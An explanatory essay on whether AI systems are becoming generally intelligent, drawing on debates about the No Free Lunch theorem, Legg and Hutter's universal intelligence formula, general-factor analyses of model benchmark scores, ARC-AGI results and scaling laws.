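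They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into the shape of images and trained computer vision networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure to exploit, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, was far more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple sequences.

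Wolpert warns that merely pointing out that the real world is uneven doesn't show which algorithm suits it. Goldblum and colleagues go further by identifying the unevenness and showing that neural networks share it. But their evidence shows that one way of learning works on many separate problems, each with its own trained network. It doesn't show that a single trained network can handle all those problems at once without negative transfer.

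The theorem therefore gives little support to specialists, since a specialist does no better than a generalist when averaged over all possible problems. It does show that every successful learner, including the human brain, starts with a preference for some patterns over others. But if "specialised" only means having such a preference, then everything that learns is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a chess program from a person.

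### A formula for generality

Long before this dispute, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined general ability precisely enough to write it as an equation. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions. In one example, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

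They define universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that selects the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
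- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.
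- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's score, the sum of its weighted rewards over all environments.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, does very badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is high, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had earned reward and usually repeating the best one, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

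The weights are also why the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to the formula. Simple environments count for more than complicated ones, so agents no longer tie, and one agent, called AIXI, is the best in theory. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong in so many environments. That would be a good objection to a target that a machine had to reach, but a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it. Engineers compare engines by efficiency, for example, although no engine can be 100% efficient.

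The choice of weights is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects that justification. How simple something is also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that with a suitable language almost any preference can be presented as a preference for simplicity. They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner can already access. For a system connected to the web, for instance, an entire published program can count as simple because a short command will download it.

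The formula shows that general intelligence can be a coherent idea, though its scale is somewhat arbitrary. Like the "Levels of AGI" scheme, the formula doesn't help locate general intelligence in a system, because Legg and Hutter placed no limits on how the agent works inside.

### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025. The Decoder reports that he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program with enough time and memory. He concluded that their architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more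 remarkable that humans had invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas. They think humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

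Neither argument settles much. Being able to run any program is too easy a test, since a laptop with enough memory passes it without being intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but is usually much slower, so if intelligence includes acting quickly enough, the imitation could be much less intelligent than the original.

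But almost all the functions counted in the "tiny fraction" argument are like the coin tosses, with no pattern for anyone to find, so being unable to learn them is hardly a flaw in human intelligence. The argument would be stronger if people couldn't learn to solve most of the *structured* problems that matter to them, and chess doesn't show that.

Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about the state of the technology than about the concept of general intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026), and LeCun also doubted that large language models would lead to it. Hassabis later sounded more optimistic, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). LeCun still held that current models weren't intelligent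 because, in his view, intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In the same month as Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, *Nature* published the opposite conclusion. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a philosopher, a data scientist, a linguist and an AI ethics specialist answer yes.

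They require breadth, which is ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which is strong performance within those fields. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they don't require a humanlike way of working. Erika Johnson, in a summary for their university, writes that they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, the next is expert work such as gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

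This doesn't refute LeCun, because Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody has it and call it coherent, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Easwaran considers that the important step. The philosopher Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, objects that their standard shifts. They first require a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss tasks that need a body as a human-centred requirement.

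Other critics accept the performance but deny that it amounts to intelligence. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known way language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* grants that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics but still holds that treating such performance as general intelligence is a confusion. Better results can't overcome an objection of this kind, so it also gives no basis for predicting which results future systems will fail to achieve.

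### Strange intelligence

A third position is that general intelligence exists but has no single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise the common picture of AI climbing from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are many possible goals and no neutral way to weight them. For any formula that combines them into one number, including Legg and Hutter's, someone could propose an equally plausible formula that gives a very different result. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Chen and colleagues, and concludes that human-level intelligence is such a mixture of abilities that AI both has it and lacks it.

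Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses combine in ways we don't see in people. An image classifier may sort thousands of photographs correctly and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They see this mistake as a blind spot, comparable to a human optical illusion, rather than as a sign that the classifier falls far below us on a single scale of intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about an AI's other abilities from a high IQ score, even if such scores are informative about people. Whether an AI's results on different tests correlate is a separate, statistical question.

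Some systems can be compared for generality even without a single scale. If one system can do everything another can and more, it is more general however one weights the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The claim about built-in general intelligence needs only this kind of distinction between broad and narrow systems, not an exact ranking.

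### Disputes about words and disputes about machines

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. A system that passes on one mix of tasks can fail after a very small change in the mix. Much of the disagreement disappears once the speakers specify these things. LeCun means something like all possible problems, while Chen and colleagues mean the abilities of an individual person, so both can be right. Hassabis and LeCun agree that Carlsen loses to computers at chess, that he learned a game evolution never prepared him for, and that finite systems must specialise to some degree, but they disagree about whether to call such an intelligence general.

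Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. The proposed replacement for AGI, a system that could learn to beat humans at anything they do, would have a great deal of general intelligence in the ordinary sense of the term. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect such a system to need generic knowledge, acquired from unlabelled data, before it specialises. So LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists doesn't rule out a built-in general ability to learn.

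Other parts of the dispute do lead to different predictions about AI systems. If negative transfer is common, meaning that learning one task often makes a model worse at another, developers with a fixed budget should get better results from separate specialists, and broad models should fall further behind as the list of tasks grows. If tasks mostly share structure, a broad model should keep up or gain from the variety. Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that any single architecture will be enough. They expect adaptation to require a hierarchy of different models, including a world model that can simulate the results of actions. Hassabis thinks one architecture could in principle learn anything computable, so his argument gives no reason to expect such a hierarchy.

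They also make a prediction about language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a fixed chance $e$ of being a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through $n$ tokens without one is $(1-e)^n$. With a 1% error rate, a model would get through 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never notice and correct one. If both assumptions were true, language models should fail almost completely at long tasks. But in METR's tests, models usually complete some hours-long software tasks, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

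## Do AI test scores point to one general ability or to many separate skills?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a model's score in mathematics is a good guide to its score in history. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. We would not expect AI models' scores to follow this pattern if they had a separate skill for each subject, so it looks like evidence of a general ability inside each model. But other causes could also produce it, and a single model's best and worst abilities can still be very far apart.

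### How one number can summarise many scores

Here are made-up scores for five models on three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Algebra | Programming | History | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 33 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50 | 37 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 80 | 63 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 | 67 |
| Average of all models | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Each model's average and the difficulty of each test are enough to estimate all of that model's scores to within 7 points. Programming scores are typically 10 points below a model's average, and history scores are 10 points above it. For model D, the estimates are 63 in algebra, 53 in programming and 73 in history. The real scores are 60, 50 and 80.

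Variance measures how much scores differ. In this table, the squared distances between each score and its test's average add up to 3,000, while the squared errors of the guesses add up to 267. One number per model therefore accounts for about 91% of the variance. If the models that were good at algebra had been bad at history, the models' averages would have been much closer together and explained far less of the variance.

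Factor analysis is a more careful version of this. It looks for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that best accounts for what the tests have in common, and it lets some tests depend on that factor more than others. Principal component analysis is a related method that summarises all the variance in the scores, including variance unique to one test, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

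The percentage mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The made-up tests have an average correlation of 0.87, which gives 91% again. With three uncorrelated tests the formula still gives 33%, so a large first component means less when there are only a few tests. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

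### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single quantity, *g* for general intelligence, explained these correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that such tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance. Later psychologists arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

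The statistical evidence for *g* is very solid. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that independently constructed sets of tests yield *g* factors that correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Whether *g* is a real capacity that causes people to do well is much more controversial. It could instead only summarise their scores, as a share index summarises share prices without moving them.

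The *g* factor also describes differences between people, not how much any of them can do. Ilić and Gignac point out that it appears at all levels of ability. A group of weak AI models could have a strong general factor, while a group of identical superhuman models would have none because their scores would not differ. Finding a general factor in AI scores is therefore not evidence that AGI has arrived or is close.

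### What the studies of AI models found

The first sizeable study pointed towards several abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed older models such as GPT-3 and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, so improving one ability may have harmed another. The study had barely more models than tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar results.

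Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They downloaded the results of 3,862 from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and found one dominant factor in the scores of the remaining 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. Part of the reason may be that models don't get tired, so their tests can have hundreds of questions, and longer tests contain less random error. But the average correlation was still 0.63 when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the short tests. The tests were also less varied than a good human battery, and none covered spatial ability.

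Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced benchmark scores (results on standard tests) to a few underlying dimensions and used these to predict how models from different families would do on other tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its late 2025 analysis of the data behind the index, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a second component of borderline significance in addition to the main one. Models that scored high on this second component were good at using computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

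Two studies from 2026 used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind scores on ten common benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) used newer models and included tests of paid professional work. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for about 79% of the variance across 12 tests, compared with a threshold of about 15% for random data. The second component accounted for less than random data might produce.

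| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from an index of 39 | about half for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% for the first component |

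The number of factors depends partly on the researchers' choices. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor because they included several tests of raw text prediction, which the later studies left out. They found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, including a wide enough variety of tests. The number also depends on the rule for when to stop counting factors. Zhu cites a study that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors among 44 benchmarks.

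Even creativity seems to have its own general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. It still explained 76.8% after the researchers statistically removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This suggests that creative performance may be partly separate from reasoning. But a larger model or training budget could also improve creative work in every domain at once, and controlling for reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove that effect.

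### What else could make the scores rise together

The simplest alternative explanation for the correlated scores is that some models are bigger than others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning and language tasks and found a dominant factor that rose with the number of parameters. When he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell considerably, from 0.64 to 0.48, but it was still about as strong as the correlation between people's test scores.

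Developers of the leading models rarely publish their size, so Zhu used release dates. The date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Correcting for it reduced the factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true reduction could be zero. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data, where the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Some of those benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

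Larger and newer models could be better at everything because they have more general ability, so differences in size and release date don't rule out such an ability. But these differences make a general factor unsurprising among models of very different ages. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative.

Psychologists have also shown how *g* could arise without any single ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small, independent skills, and that scores correlate because different tests use some of the same skills. If there were 100 such skills and each test used a random 50, any two tests would share about 25, half of what each uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5, as human scores do. If each test used 73 of the 100, the correlation would be about 0.73, the figure Ilić and Gignac found for AI. Such overlap is quite plausible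 for language models, since almost every test requires a model to process a question, keep track of its details and answer in the right format.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. On their account, abilities start out independent but help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, for example, and reading then adds to the child's vocabulary. In a stripped-down version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit $k$ plus a fraction $c$ of the other:

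$$x_1 = k_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = k_2 + c\,x_1$$

If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the final levels is $2c/(1+c^2)$. When $c$ is only one quarter, the correlation is 0.47. The counterpart in AI would be transfer during training, for example if practice at programming also made a model better at logic puzzles.

A general factor can appear even when no component of a system is general. Suppose a hundred furniture companies each buy one specialist system to judge damage, another to schedule deliveries and a third to check refund claims, and richer companies buy better versions of all three. Scores on the three tasks would correlate strongly across the companies, and factor analysis would find a general factor that reflected their budgets.

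AI developers may be doing something similar. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" world, where developers must pay for progress in each field separately but pay for all of them because customers want everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world.

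There is also some evidence that a general ability underlies the scores. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well on a large programming test in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. Both results suggest that training in one area improves performance in others. Epoch AI still considers it an open question why scores on different tests correlate, and is less sure how far training carries over to tasks that are hard to grade.

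For the claim that general intelligence will be a built-in part of AI systems, these worlds differ mostly in cost. A general core doesn't require a single underlying ability, because one network could contain thousands of small skills and still do all the work in the furniture company's product. But in a contingent world, developers would have to pay to add each new skill, and the network would have a smaller advantage over specialists on a task that nobody had prepared for. Looking inside the networks could help show which world is real, but more of the usual test scores probably won't.

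Whatever causes the general factor, it is useful for predicting a model's score on a test, at least when the battery already contains similar tests. Zhu left out each test of professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of those tests explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors explained 81%, but this improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

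### The same model can be very uneven

Models can rank in the same order on every test and still all score high on one test and close to zero on another. Correlations between test scores don't show this gap, because they compare models with one another, not a model's strengths with its weaknesses. An average score can hide it too. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that a real property called intelligence lies behind its performance. They compare two models with the same average, one that solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and another that fails some trivial tasks but solves some very hard ones. They count the first as more general because its failures are more predictable.

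Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe such a profile in detail in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
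|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Whether GPT-5's abilities are more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one, which is clearly progress towards breadth. But the gap between the best and worst ability grew from 8 points to 10, because mathematics and writing reached the maximum while long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them, stayed at zero. Adding the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, both models would have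 had a total of zero.

Both the equal weights and the list of abilities are choices. The list comes from studies of how people differ, and AI abilities may divide up differently. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer models have closed at least one gap that looked very wide in the summer of 2026.

The evidence for that comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed to be manageable for ordinary people without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver works out a puzzle's rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a third version made of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with humans. ARC Prize lists these results, among others, for the second half of 2026.

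| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

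In July, GPT-5.6 could solve nearly all the puzzles but hardly any of the games. Less than two months later, its successor scored almost perfectly on both. The smaller models in the table still do much better on the puzzles than on the games. Inkling 2 Small is two points behind GPT-6.2 on the first test and 97 points behind on the third, so an easy test can make two models look alike when one is far more adaptable than the other.

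Part of GPT-6's result came from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% in a standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and compressed long histories. The model did the reasoning in both cases, which fits the view that the scores reflect one general ability, but it needed the added memory to apply that reasoning fully.

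Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't regard it as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Some gaps have narrowed quickly, as the ARC-AGI results show, but the weaknesses known at any moment are a biased sample. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, models would keep looking uneven even as their abilities evened out, because researchers would keep replacing solved tests with ones that expose new weaknesses.

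Krakauer reports what looks like the opposite trend. On four older benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialised in reasoning. This could mean that abilities are becoming more separate, but the second group has only four models, and with so few, the first component would typically account for more than half of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Some of the benchmarks had also become so easy that the best models barely differed on them, which weakens correlations even if abilities have not become more separate.

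AI systems still had other weaknesses in 2026. Epoch AI judged that their visual and spatial reasoning lagged behind their reasoning about text, although it was improving fast. ScienceBlog's *AI Can Win a Gold Medal in Mathematics* (2026), an article on the annual AI Index report, reports that AI succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

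Learning from experience has been the most persistent weakness. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. The models weren't bad at the game, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence they improved with practice. ARC-AGI-3 also requires learning, but only within a single short game. A person hired by the furniture company would be much better at the job after six months, whereas a model that can't retain what it learns would need its developers or some added form of memory to improve.

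## Why did AI move from task-specific systems to general-purpose models, and will that continue?

Ten years ago, developers usually trained a separate model for each job, such as translating text or filtering spam. They now build many products on a few general-purpose models, and many people expect this trend to continue. Their case is a trajectory argument, which infers where AI is going from the direction of past change and the forces behind it. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

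1. Methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on what their designers know about the task.
2. Training one model on broad data gives it broad ability, and better training makes that ability broader.
3. Developers will have more computing power and data, or better ways of using what they have.
4. Models will therefore become more general.
5. General-purpose models will therefore stay at the centre of AI systems.

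The first four steps are not enough to support the last one, because models could become more general every year and still be replaced by specialized systems that cost less or work better. But the earlier steps are worth checking first, because the conclusion loses most of its support if models stop becoming more general.

### From one model per task to one model for most tasks

If the furniture company had wanted software to sort its letters in 2015, its staff would have labelled several thousand old letters as damage claims, delivery questions or refund requests, and a developer would have trained a classifier on them. A translation system would have needed its own data and network, and would have gained almost nothing from the classifier.

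In 2018 pretraining followed by fine-tuning became the standard method for language tasks. Google's BERT learned from books and Wikipedia by predicting hidden words. Anyone could then add a small output layer and fine-tune the network on labelled examples, and Jacob Devlin and his colleagues set new records on eleven language tasks this way. The furniture company would have needed far fewer labelled letters with this method, because the network had already learned a lot about English. But it would still have needed a separate model for each task, since a copy tuned to sort letters couldn't translate them.

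GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made even fine-tuning optional. Tom Brown and his colleagues showed that the model could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. The company could paste in four letters with the correct labels, then a fifth without one, and the model would supply the missing label. With a different prompt, the same network could translate. GPT-3 was often worse than fine-tuned models, but it had acquired the ability to learn from prompts by predicting text, without anyone training it specifically to do so.

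Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford named such networks "foundation models" in 2021. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished by itself but serves as a common base for many applications. They also described a trend they called homogenisation: almost all the best language systems had come to depend on a handful of models and so inherited the same flaws. This is very close to the general core reading, and they presented it as something that had already happened.

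Developers then added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For ChatGPT, in 2022, the scores reflected human opinions of its replies. For o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, many of the scores came from problems with checkable answers, and the model learned to work through a long series of steps before replying. Models that do this are called reasoning models. Developers have since connected them to tools and control code to make agents. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge.

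Until about 2022, each of these changes reduced the work developers had to do for each new task. Reinforcement learning partly reversed this, because someone has to choose the tasks and devise a way to score them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known defence of the first premise in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but that as computing gets cheaper, simpler methods that search or learn on a larger scale eventually overtake the hand-built ones. Chess researchers had tried to encode human strategy, for example, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech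 recognition and computer vision.

In Sutton's essay, however, "general" describes the method, not the system it produces. Deep Blue used a general method, search, but could only play chess. DeepMind later used one learning algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The bitter lesson could therefore be true even if most AI systems were specialized. It is mainly an argument against general architectures whose parts engineers design in advance.

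Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use huge amounts of computing power but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as search overtook hand-coded chess strategy.

Recent progress has also depended less on ever-larger training runs than many outsiders assumed. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more. Anthropic attributes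 much of the improvement to better algorithms.

This is less of a problem for Sutton than it seems, because many better algorithms work by making more computing power useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs, or even make them worse, but help more as the runs grow. An algorithm of this kind wouldn't have helped much in 2015, when training runs were much smaller.

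### Ngo's two routes to general intelligence

The second premise, that broad training gives broad ability, matters most for generality. In his 2020 essay *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo distinguished two ways an AI could come to do many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers train it on each task. Ngo compared this to electricity, which is useful for almost everything, though people had to design a separate device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and can then do new tasks with little or no specific training. His main example is humans, since evolution never selected us for skill at mathematics or running a company.

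Ngo expected the task-based route to work well where data are plentiful. But he thought it would struggle with jobs like a chief executive's, where the results of decisions take years to appear, so there are few examples to learn from. An AI would have to do such jobs using skills it had learned on other tasks. He saw the two routes as ends of a spectrum, and GPT-3 as a sign that the second could work.

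Either route could produce a single model that does thousands of jobs, so we can't tell from the number of jobs which route developers have taken. But if the furniture company moved into hotel bookings, a model from the generalisation-based route would need little more than the new policy document, whereas one from the task-based route would need new training.

### What scaling laws predict

Pretraining became the main source of broad ability partly because its results were predictable. Developers measure these results by loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. In Raschka's example, the model receives "I really like" and the researcher notes the probability it gives to the next word, "chocolate". The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities across all tokens.

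In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the loss.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens of training text.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The estimate was 1.69.
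- $A$ and $a$ determine how much a limited number of parameters adds to the loss. The estimates were 406.4 and 0.34.
- $B$ and $b$ do the same for limited data. The estimates were 410.7 and 0.28.

The team used these results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

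DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but learned from only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99, although the two models took similar computing power to train. Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability, which persuaded developers that they had been making models too large for their data.

A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would take about a hundred times the computing power to train, and its predicted loss is 1.81. The part of the loss that training can remove would halve, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the typical probability the model gives to the right token would rise only from 14% to 16%.

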